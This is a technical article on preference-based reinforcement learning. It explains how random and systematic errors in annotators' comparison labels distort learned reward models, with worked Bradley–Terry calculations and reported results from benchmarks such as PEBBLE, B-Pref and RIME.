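# Learning from non-optimal experts in preference-based reinforcement learning: how wrong comparison labels affect the learned reward

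## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what makes an expert non-optimal

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a software agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, without a written formula for what the agent should achieve. People called annotators watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair. A program fits a numerical reward to those choices, and the agent then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Developers of language models use the same idea, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators sometimes choose wrongly because they press the wrong key, miss a detail, or apply a standard that the designers did not have in mind. Researchers, working mostly in simulated robotics and games, have tried to measure how far these mistakes distort the learned reward and how much of the distortion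 an algorithm can correct.

### From clips to a reward model

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action (the torques on those joints). Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward, which is a number, after every action. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted slightly, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. This works well when the reward is easy to write, as with points in a game. It is much less clear how to write one for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives these two examples as reasons to learn the reward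 from people instead.

The annotators watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Each clip showed a segment, which is a short sequence of the agent's states and actions. An annotator could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", which made the program discard the pair.

The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to every state and action. Adding up its numbers over segment A gives a total R(A), and likewise R(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns the two totals into a probability that the annotator prefers A:

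P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. Chess ratings work in a similar way: a gap in Elo points predicts how often the stronger player wins. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

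loss = −[ y · log P(A over B) + (1 − y) · log P(B over A) ]

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if the annotator chose B, and one half for a tie.

Suppose the current reward model gives segment A a total of 3 and segment B a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance of a vote for A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for A and 0 for B. A vote for A gives a slope of −0.27, which widens the gap between the two rewards, and a vote for B gives a slope of 0.73, which narrows it. An unexpected label therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, and the size of the change doesn't depend on whether the label is correct.

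The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions when the segments are equally long. This is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation before using them to train the agent.

### The loop

Reward learning and policy learning take turns, and the annotator sits in the middle:

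1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy and stores what happened.
2. The program cuts segments from this experience and chooses pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three disagreed most.
3. The annotator labels the pairs.
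4. The program refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far (in some versions, only to the most recent few thousand).
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against the refitted reward, and the agent goes back to acting.

Annotators need to keep labeling throughout training because an improving policy reaches states that no annotator has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The labels in that experiment came from a program and contained no deliberate errors, so a bad policy is not by itself evidence that the annotator was unreliable.

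Most later work on annotator error uses *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which makes three additions to this loop to get more out of each human answer.

The first is exploratory pre-training. An untrained robot twitches at random, so a person comparing two clips of it has little basis for preferring either. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore before anybody labels anything, for 10,000 time steps in the original experiments. During this phase, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in its memory, which encourages it to visit unfamiliar states. The first clips the annotator sees are then more varied and coherent.

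The second is off-policy learning. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. These work well when the reward keeps changing, but they need a lot of experience. PEBBLE uses Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly.

When the program reuses old experience, the rewards stored in the buffer come from reward models it has since replaced. PEBBLE's third addition, relabelling, corrects this by recomputing every stored reward each time the program refits the reward model. On a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance considerably and that pre-training improved it further. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 error-free labels matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García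 and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on PEBBLE and keeps its feedback schedule, which on robot-arm tasks is 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps.

### The optimal annotator, and the rationality coefficient

Researchers in this field judge whether an annotator is optimal by using the reference reward, the reward function that comes with a benchmark task and is known to the experimenters but hidden from the agent. An optimal annotator always prefers the segment with the higher total reference reward. Papers also call the annotator an "expert", "teacher" or "oracle", but an "expert" may well be a contractor who has read only brief instructions about the task.

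Real annotators fall short of this, and the commonest way to express by how much is the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

If the true total rewards of two segments differ by 1, an annotator with β = 5 picks the better segment 99% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks at random. As β grows without limit, the annotator becomes optimal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that many researchers leave β out of the formula, which implicitly sets it to 1.

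Comparisons alone do not determine β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't distinguish a careless annotator with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward. For this calibration, Ghosal and colleagues first asked people to give feedback according to a reward function that the experimenters already knew, then fitted β to the answers.

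An annotator with a finite β is already non-optimal, but the reward model can account for these errors. They occur often on pairs with similar rewards and rarely on pairs with very different rewards, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Labels cause more problems when they depart from this pattern, which they do in at least four ways.

**Random slips.** An annotator who loses concentration may press the wrong key, and this is no less likely when the difference between the clips is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by chance, so the assumed error rate on the clearest pairs is 5%, and the predicted probability of any choice never exceeds 0.95. For a pair with a reward gap of 4, this assumption lowers the loss for a wrong label from 4.0 to 2.7.

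**Errors tied to the content of the pair.** Some pairs are hard to judge for reasons other than the reward gap. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) give two examples in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*: two clips that look nearly alike, and a clip in which a football matters to the outcome but is barely visible. They describe a non-expert annotator by a function N(A, B), the probability that the annotator flips the correct label for clips A and B. If N is the same for all pairs, the errors are uniform noise, the random slips of the previous paragraph. If N depends on what the clips contain, the noise is feature-dependent.

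Two annotators with the same error rate can therefore affect a reward model quite differently. Suppose both get 20% of their labels wrong. The first makes mistakes at random, so correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by four to one on every kind of pair. The second mislabels all the pairs with the hidden ball, which make up a fifth of the total, and labels the rest correctly. The reward model then receives no correct labels for pairs with the hidden ball, however many more labels it gets from the second annotator.

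The Bradley–Terry model, as applied here, assumes that people compare the summed reward of each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people attend more to the quality of the decisions, which they measure by regret, or how much a segment loses compared with acting optimally from the same starting point. In their illustration, every time step has a reward of −1. One agent takes two good steps and another takes two bad ones, so both segments total −2 and summed reward doesn't favor either. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the regrets of such a pair as 0 and 4. The 4 follows if the second agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Replacing summed reward with regret in the logistic formula raises the chance of preferring the good steps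 from 50% to 98%. A third candidate, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), is the change in expected return, which combines the reward earned during the segment with the value of the states where it starts and ends. An annotator who judges by regret or by change in expected return may be perfectly consistent and still give labels that contradict the reference reward.

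**Reversed labels.** An annotator may systematically prefer the worse segment, out of malice or perhaps after misreading the instructions. In the formula, this is a negative β. At β = −1 and a gap of 1, the annotator picks the worse segment 73% of the time. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that this is very different from noise. Reliably reversed labels carry as much information about the reward as correct ones and only need to be inverted, while random labels carry none. But if a single annotator supplies all the labels, the reversal can't be detected from the loss, because a reward model with every sign flipped fits the reversed labels just as well as the true one fits unreversed ones. Hosseini and colleagues address this by using several annotators and assuming that the reliable ones outnumber the reversed ones.

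### Judging a performance without being able to give one

These failings have little to do with whether the annotator could perform the task. A person can see that a simulated one-legged robot has fallen over without knowing which torques would have kept it up. Christiano and colleagues gave this as a main reason for using comparisons, which suit tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. Their contractors received short written criteria, for instance that the centre of the robot should move to the right. For the Atari games, they also had to play for five minutes first, long enough to understand the game but not to play it well.

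So poor labels are a different problem from poor demonstrations. A demonstration is a long chain of choices, each of which can go wrong. Someone who picks the right action 95% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake in about 8% of attempts, and a learner that imitates these demonstrations also copies the mistakes. A comparison is a single choice between two things the agent has already done, and other labels can outweigh it if it is wrong. In simulations on small grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons gave more information about the reward than demonstrations when the person was very error-prone, but less when the person was more rational.

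Skill has some effect on judgment. Knox and colleagues concede that their regret model assumes people can tell an optimal segment from a suboptimal one, and that this is less true when people lack expertise. Someone who knows where to look is also less likely to miss the hidden football.

### Scripted annotators, and when a "wrong" label is not a mistake

Most of the evidence about annotator error comes from experiments without human annotators. They use a scripted annotator, a program that computes the reference return of both segments and reports which is higher, with or without deliberate errors. This saves human time. A PEBBLE learning curve with 1,400 labels, averaged over the customary ten runs, takes 14,000 labels. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues recorded, a person would need 12 to 19 hours to label the data for one method on one task. A scripted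 annotator also lets the experimenter set the error rate exactly and score the finished policy against the known reference reward. For these reasons, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a widely used set of scripted annotators with specific flaws, while accepting that they need not resemble real people. The main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still use only error-free scripted labels.

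Any label that contradicts the reference reward counts as an error, but sometimes the reference reward is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on the standard reward for a two-legged walker earned top scores while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons by human trainers, it walked on both. A trainer who prefers a two-legged gait to a higher-scoring hop is presumably choosing what the task's designers wanted, but a scripted benchmark would mark the label as wrong. In a milder case, standard robotics rewards subtract points for large torques, which annotators can't see in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties for that reason. If the penalties had stayed, honest annotators' labels would have counted as errors on every pair that the torques decided.

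Knox and colleagues describe a case where the reward may be fine but the clip is too short. One car is speeding towards a brick wall and has not yet hit it, while another has just escaped the wall with a scrape. The first segment has the higher summed reward because the crash lies outside the clip, but most people would surely choose the second. Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent such choices by telling contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, which in effect asks people to choose by summed reward, as the formula assumes they do.

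It seems best to keep the word "error" for labels that are wrong by the annotator's own standard, which the annotator would take back after a closer look. A label that reflects a settled preference different from the reference reward is a disagreement, and whether to correct for it depends on whose preferences the agent is supposed to serve. Errors and disagreements are hard to tell apart in data. Repeating a question exposes random slips, because the answers vary, but it can't distinguish a settled preference from a consistent oversight, because an annotator who always misses the same detail gives the same wrong answer each time.

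The problem is more common with several annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each with four annotations, and found substantive disagreement about the better response in about 39% of them, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of that. But in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn against reading every stable-looking answer as a value. They place annotators' answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", given by people who hold no opinion, to genuine preferences, with opinions made up on the spot somewhere between. On this view, an annotator sometimes has no preference to report, and the resulting label is neither an error nor a disagreement.

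## Random labelling errors and what they do to the learned reward

Slips of the finger are the easiest errors to analyse because they don't depend on the clips being compared. Under uniform noise, the annotator reverses each label with the same probability ε. If ε is below one half, the more common answer on each pair is still the right one, given enough labels. However, a reward model fits rewards to the frequencies of the answers, not just to which answer is more common, so uniform flips still distort the fitted rewards, more on some pairs than on others.

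### Large gaps shrink more than small ones

Let Δ be the true difference in total reward between segments A and B, and let σ be the logistic function, so that an annotator who never slips prefers A with probability σ(Δ). An annotator who sometimes slips will vote for A either after preferring A and pressing the right key, or after preferring B and pressing the wrong one. The total probability of a vote for A is

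q = (1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε (1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(Δ)

The standard reward model makes no allowance for slips. Given many labels on this pair, it fits best when its predicted probability equals q, and that happens when the fitted gap is the logit of q:

fitted gap = ln( q / (1 − q) )

With ε = 0.1, a true gap of 1 gives σ(Δ) = 0.731 and q = 0.685, so the fitted gap is 0.78. True gaps of 2 and 3 give fitted gaps of 1.42 and 1.83. However large the true gap, q can't exceed 0.9, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.20. The fitted gap is about 80% of the true gap when the true gap is very small, 61% when it is 3, and 22% when it is 10.

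These fitted gaps are also inconsistent with one another. Suppose segments A, B and C have total rewards of 3, 2 and 0. In any reward function, the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But the fitted gaps are 0.78 between A and B, 1.42 between B and C, and 1.83 between A and C, and the first two add up to about 2.2. No single reward function can match all three, so training produces a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotator saw. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1, unlimited labels, and a reward model that can give each segment any total.

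| Pairs the annotator labels | Learned gap A–B | Learned gap B–C | Learned gap A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True gaps) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All three, equally often | 0.69 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| A–B and B–C only | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| A–B and A–C only | 0.78 | 1.06 | 1.83 |
| B–C and A–C only | 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.83 |

The true gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The learned ratio ranges from 1.4 to 3.4, although the annotator and the error rate are the same in every row.

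The learned reward ranks A, B and C correctly in every case, but an agent choosing between uncertain outcomes also needs to know how much better one is than another. Suppose one action leads to B for certain, while another leads to A with 60% probability and to C otherwise. Under the true reward, the certain option is worth 2 and the gamble 1.8. If the annotator labelled only the pairs A–B and A–C, the certain option is worth 1.06 under the learned reward and the gamble 1.10, so the agent chooses the gamble.

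A low rationality coefficient β has no such effect. An annotator with β = 0.5 produces frequencies of σ(0.5Δ), so the fitted gaps are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These are consistent with each other (0.5 + 1 = 1.5) and describe the true reward divided by two, which has the same best policy. Yet this annotator is wrong more often on all three pairs (38%, 27% and 18%) than the annotator with β = 1 and 10% slips (32%, 20% and 14%). The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the distortion. A reward model would also avoid the distortion if its predictions allowed for slips at the correct rate, as Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers.

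### When the ranking survives

For any ε below one half, q rises with Δ and exceeds one half whenever A is truly better. This preserves the ranking if the annotator compares every pair of segments equally often and the reward model can give each segment any total reward. The Bradley–Terry fit makes each segment's predicted number of wins equal its observed number, and with enough labels a better segment wins more comparisons even when some labels are flipped.

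When pairs are sampled unevenly, random labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two segments. Suppose segments D, E and A have total rewards of 0, 3 and 4. The annotator compares A only with D. E is linked to D through two intermediate segments with totals of 1 and 2, each of which the annotator compares only with its neighbours. At ε = 0.1, the learned gap between A and D shrinks from 4 to 2.05. The three gaps between E and D shrink from 1 to 0.78 each, for a total of 2.33. The reward model therefore ranks E above A, and more labels on the same pairs won't correct it.

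A reward model with few parameters can fail in a similar way. Suppose the true reward for a segment of a robot walking is the robot's speed plus its uprightness, and the model learns one weight for each. If the labelled pairs differ either by 1 unit of speed or by 4 units of uprightness, the learned weights are 0.78 for speed and 0.51 for uprightness. The model then wrongly assigns a higher reward to 1 extra unit of speed than to 1.4 extra units of uprightness. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they also extrapolate from the labelled segments to many more unlabelled ones.

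The last danger is an error rate near one half. At ε = 0.4, the ceiling on fitted gaps falls to 0.41, and a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.19. The majority is still right given enough labels, but many more are needed. On a pair with one obviously better segment, the majority of 11 labels is wrong about 25% of the time at ε = 0.4, compared with about 0.03% at ε = 0.1.

### The price in labels

The number of extra labels follows from the same formula. Take two segments with nearly equal rewards, so that σ(Δ) is close to one half. Without slips, the better segment's share of the votes exceeds one half by σ(Δ) − 1/2. With slips, the excess is only (1 − 2ε) times as large. The variance of a single label is about 1/4 in both cases, and the sampling error of an average over n labels falls with the square root of n. Detecting the smaller excess equally reliably therefore takes more labels by a factor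 of

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

Random labelling errors multiply the number of labels needed to identify the better of two segments by about 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. If the segments' true rewards differ by 0.2, about 270 labels without random errors give a 95% chance that the majority favours the better segment. At an error rate of 30%, about 1,700 labels are needed for the same chance.

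When one segment is clearly better, a learner still needs few labels to tell which one it is, but slips make the size of the gap harder to estimate. At a true gap of 3, an annotator who never slips votes for the worse segment about 5% of the time, and the learner estimates the gap from how rare those votes are. At ε = 0.1, votes for the worse segment rise to 14%, and about 70% of them are slips. Estimating the gap to the same precision then takes about four times as many labels, even if the learner knows ε.

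Reward errors at each step can add up over an episode. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is off by at most δ per step, on average over the states and actions of a policy, then the agent's estimate of that policy's long-run value is off by at most δ divided by one minus the discount factor. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, that is 100δ. This worst-case bound covers the error in the value estimate, which may not affect the agent's decisions. For example, a reward that is too high by δ everywhere reaches the bound exactly but doesn't change what the agent should do. The harm comes from errors that differ between the options the agent is choosing from, as in the gamble above.

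### Six scripted annotators

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that imitates several human failings. For each pair of segments, it first skips the question if the better segment falls short of a minimum reward. It then declares a tie if the two rewards are close enough. Otherwise it samples a preference from the Bradley–Terry model with a chosen β, and finally reverses the answer with probability ε. They switched on one failing at a time, which gave six annotators. The returns in the table come from later runs of PEBBLE by Cheng and colleagues, who did not test the Stoc annotator.

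| Annotator | Behaviour | Setting | PEBBLE's return on Walker | PEBBLE's return on Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher reference reward | β → ∞, ε = 0 | 877 | 620 |
| Stoc | Samples from the Bradley–Terry model | β = 1 | – | – |
| Mistake | Gives Oracle's answer, reversed at random | β → ∞, ε = 0.1 | 749 | 292 |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both segments are poor | Oracle with a minimum reward | 904 | 776 |
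| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are close | Oracle with a tie threshold | 931 | 743 |
| Myopic | Gives most weight to the end of the clip | Oracle with weights falling by 10% per step back | 763 | 623 |

Walker is a two-legged robot and Quadruped is a four-legged one, and both have to walk. Because reward scales differ between tasks and change as the agent improves, the thresholds for Skip and Equal are adjusted during training. Both equal a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a segment. For a policy that collects a total reward of 500 in a 1,000-step episode, the threshold for a 50-step segment is 2.5. The Myopic annotator gives much less weight to earlier steps, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment account for about 65% of the judgment.

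Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with these annotators on the two walking tasks and on two robot-arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping a ball into a hole). PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer on-policy learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. For a fair comparison, they gave both algorithms the exploratory pre-training and the same rule for choosing pairs. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two annotators that give outright wrong labels.

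The damage from random labelling errors depends heavily on the task. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels cut PEBBLE's return by more than half on Quadruped and by 15% on Walker. It reduced the success rate of the button-pressing arm only from 100% to 93%.

The argument that a constant β only rescales the reward assumes unlimited labels, so Stoc's poor results don't contradict it. The largest budget on the walking tasks was 2,000 labels. Stoc labels pairs with small reward differences almost at random, and the errors don't average out over a few hundred such labels. Stoc's error rate also depends on the units of the reward.

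The Mistake annotator also departs from the derivation above because its preferences are deterministic before the flip. The correct segment wins 90% of the time, so the best-fitting gap for any single pair is ln 9, regardless of the true gap's size. Oracle's labels also contain no information about size, because the best-fitting gap is infinite for every pair. In these experiments, the reward model has to recover sizes indirectly, by finding one function of states and actions that orders many different segments.

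This may also explain why Skip and Equal beat Oracle on Quadruped in both the original and the later experiments. When two segments are almost equally good, Oracle still labels one as better, and the loss pushes their rewards apart as if the difference were large. A tie label pulls the rewards together, which is nearer the truth, so it can be more useful than a correct preference. Skip presumably helps by saving the labelling budget for segments in which the robot does something worth judging. The evidence is not very strong, though, because across the five runs of Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE's return with Oracle on Quadruped had a standard deviation of 194, which is larger than the gain from either Skip or Equal.

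The Myopic annotator made no difference to PEBBLE's performance on Quadruped but lowered it by about 13% on Walker. A robot with a steady gait earns similar rewards at every step, so the end of a clip usually represents the whole. Short memory would probably reduce performance more on a task where the important event comes early in the clip.

### Raising the error rate and buying more labels

Lee and colleagues tested one error rate, but Cheng and colleagues varied the rate, using the Mistake annotator and a fixed number of labels. They then doubled the number of labels. They tested both plain PEBBLE and RIME, their extension of it, which discards suspicious labels and reverses the most suspicious ones. The figures are returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the button task, averaged over five runs.

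| Task and base number of labels | Method | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | 20% errors, twice the labels | 30% errors, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 | 656 | 431 |
| Walker, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 | 894 | 741 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 | 212 | 165 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 | 477 | 301 |
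| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| Button Press, 10,000 | RIME | 99.9% | 92% | 39% | 93% | 80% |

RIME's performance falls slowly up to a 20% error rate and then sharply. On Walker it loses 11% of its return between error rates of 10% and 20%, and another 39% between 20% and 30%. The label-cost formula gives a rough idea of why. On near-tied pairs, 500 labels are worth about 320 clean ones at a 10% error rate, 180 at 20% and 80 at 30%. Plain PEBBLE drops sharply at a lower error rate than RIME, and on the button task it has already failed at 20%.

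The formula also predicts how many extra labels make up for the extra errors. Going from 10% to 20% errors requires 1.8 times as many labels, so doubling the labels should restore the original performance. It nearly does for RIME on the walking tasks, with scores of 894 against 909 on Walker and 477 against 484 on Quadruped. Going from 10% to 30% errors requires 4 times as many labels, and doubling them recovers only part of the loss, as expected. The agreement may be partly luck, since the standard deviations across five runs are often above 130 and the formula was derived for repeated labels on one pair.

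PEBBLE does much worse than the formula predicts. At 20% errors, twice the labels bring it to 656 on Walker, short of the 749 it reached at 10%, and on the button task they hardly help. The formula assumes that correct labels outvote wrong ones, but an annotator in this loop sees each pair only once. A wrong label can lose only to labels on similar pairs, and a large enough neural network can fit the wrong label as an exception instead. Cheng and colleagues build on the observation that networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise the noise later, which suggests that part of PEBBLE's loss comes from training on wrong labels for too long. (One of the PEBBLE figures is uncertain: the paper gives the same 125 on Quadruped for 2,000 labels in one place and, apparently, for 4,000 in another.)

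At still higher error rates, RIME gained little even from large numbers of labels. On Walker at 40% errors, its return was 498 with 1,000 labels and 555 with 10,000. At 45%, the returns were 164 and 313. At 50%, where the labels are pure chance, RIME still reached 145 with 5,000 labels and 217 with 10,000, so a return of 164 is hardly distinguishable from having learned nothing from the annotator. More labels helped somewhat more on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, where the return at 40% errors rose from 247 to 393 with ten times the labels.

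Cheng and colleagues also tested three algorithms designed to need fewer labels than PEBBLE. Averaged over five error rates on Walker, all three did worse than PEBBLE, which scored 692. SURF, which enlarges its dataset through data augmentation and semi-supervised learning, scored lowest, at 211. Some of the three matched or beat PEBBLE when errors were rare, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that trying to save labels has made these algorithms depend too much on each label being right.

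### A larger experiment, with a third of the labels changed

Walker's 500 labels are very few by language-model standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored chatbot responses, again with no people involved, and its scores served as the reference reward. Aouad and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on comparisons derived from those scores.

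To measure the benefit, they took N responses to a new prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward, and looked up its reference reward. Too large an N can worsen the result by selecting responses whose learned reward is too high, so for each M they used the best result across the values of N they tried, up to 8,192.

In the noisy version of the experiment, Aouad and colleagues sampled every label from the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, as the Stoc annotator does, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The benefit still grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels follow the curve less closely because the noise takes more labels to average out.

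These results don't show that language models tolerate an error rate that ruins a walking robot's training. First, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a flip rate of 33.6% for a reward gap of only 0.68, so a typical error here confuses two responses of similar quality. Unlike uniform flips, such errors don't compress large reward gaps. Second, the curve describes how the benefit grows with M, and its two constants can differ between clean and noisy labels, so it can fit well even if noisy labels reduce the benefit considerably at every M.

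The theory behind the curve gives some reason to think that the loss shrinks as the number of comparisons, M, grows. Aouad and colleagues treat the responses' rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, so learning from comparisons amounts to picking a high draw. The expected maximum of m draws grows only as √(2 log m), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. This limits the benefit of comparisons with or without noise, if the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting point.

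The argument that noisy labels can come close to the limit uses about √(2M) responses, each compared once with every other and ranked by its share of wins. Each share averages over many independent labels, so the expected loss from choosing the apparent winner tends to zero as M grows. As shown above, this balanced design preserves rankings.

Suppose the benefit grows slowly, in proportion to √(log M), and the only effect of noise is to divide the effective number of labels by 6.3, the factor for near-tied pairs at 30% uniform flips. By this rough calculation, noise reduces the benefit by about 16% at 600 comparisons and about 8% at 300,000. On these assumptions, random errors matter most when labels are few, as is usual in robotics.

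### A guarantee for an annotator of limited competence

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) models an annotator who chooses imprecisely, as described by the familiar coefficient β, and who also has imperfect knowledge of the reward. The reference reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the annotator judges by a private version of the weights, equal to the true ones plus normal noise with standard deviation 1/λ. A large λ means the annotator knows the reward well.

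The learner starts with N comparisons from this annotator and then requests one more in each of K episodes. Each time, it draws two guesses about the reward and the environment that are plausible given the data, computes the best policy under each guess, and shows the annotator one trajectory from each policy. The final policy is judged by its simple regret, which is how much less expected reward it earns than the best possible policy.

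With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K online comparisons, the bound on this regret is roughly proportional to √(S²AH³/K), so quadrupling the online comparisons halves it. The bound also includes a factor that falls exponentially with the number of initial comparisons, N, and falls faster when the annotator's probability of error is low. The initial comparisons help because the learner can count how often each action in each state occurred in preferred trajectories and subtract how often it occurred in rejected ones, which largely cancels random errors.

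Agnihotri and colleagues tested a practical approximation of the algorithm on two small standard problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar. Regret fell as β, λ and N increased, and a larger N reduced it substantially even with a mediocre annotator (β = 5). The algorithm needs the values of β and λ, or at least estimates of them.

The theory's treatment of λ is less convincing. In the lemma that bounds the annotator's probability of error, raising λ alone loosens the bound, although the discussion of the lemma says that a more knowledgeable annotator should make fewer errors. This may be because an error is defined as a choice against the annotator's own scores. An annotator with a small λ tends to have more extreme private weights, sees larger differences between trajectories, and so contradicts those scores less often.

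The bound also falls to zero as N grows, even for a fixed λ. This is hard to reconcile with the model, in which the annotator uses the same private weights for every comparison. More labels allow a more precise estimate of those private weights but give no information about how far they are from the true ones.

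## Systematic errors: misjudged pairs and different standards of judgment

A mistaken private view of the reward is one example of a systematic error. Such errors can arise because certain clips are hard to judge, or because an annotator judges every pair carefully but by a standard that the reward model doesn't allow for.

### Errors that depend on the pair

In the model of Li and colleagues, N(A, B) is the chance that a non-expert flips the correct label. If T(A over B) is the probability that an error-free annotator prefers segment A, the non-expert prefers A with probability

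T(A over B) · (1 − N(A, B)) + T(B over A) · N(A, B)

With enough votes, the majority picks the better segment on pairs where N is below one half and the worse segment on pairs where N is above one half.

Li and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which labels to flip:

- Similarity noise makes a flip more likely when the two segments are close together. One version measures the distance between the raw sequences of states and actions, and in the example they give, the flip probability is one divided by the squared distance, capped at 1. Another version first compresses each segment into a shorter vector with a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input from a compact code, and measures distance between the codes.
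- Magnitude noise depends on how forcefully the robot moves. Large torques make a movement look unstable, which may mislead a person about its quality. The flip probability is the logistic function of sign(Δ) · log(1 + |Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the two segments' average torques.
- Margin noise depends on the reward model. It flips the labels on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the smallest gap, up to the chosen error rate.
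- Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted sum of the margin score and either the similarity or the magnitude score, and flips the labels at the top of the ranking.
- Adversarial noise flips the labels whose wrong version agrees best with the reward model's current prediction. No real annotator could do this on purpose, since it requires knowing both the right answer and the model's prediction.

As printed, the magnitude formula oddly makes the flip probability depend on the order of the clips. If A's torques are larger by one unit, the probability is 2/3, but if the same clips appear in the opposite order, it is 1/3. The average over both orders is always one half, so Li and colleagues must have adjusted the rule to reach error rates of 10 to 40%.

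### Why a wrong label on a near-tie costs less

Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model but reverses every label on one pair of segments. If the true reward gap between the segments is 0.1, the better segment's share of the votes falls from 52% to 48%, and the fitted gap changes from 0.1 to −0.1. If the true gap is 3, the share falls from 95% to 5%, and the fitted gap changes from 3 to −3. An agent that picks the segment with the higher fitted reward loses 0.1 of true reward in the first case and 3 in the second.

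A wrong label also changes the reward model less when the two clips look alike. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a single label changes the weights in proportion to

(label − predicted probability) · (features of A − features of B)

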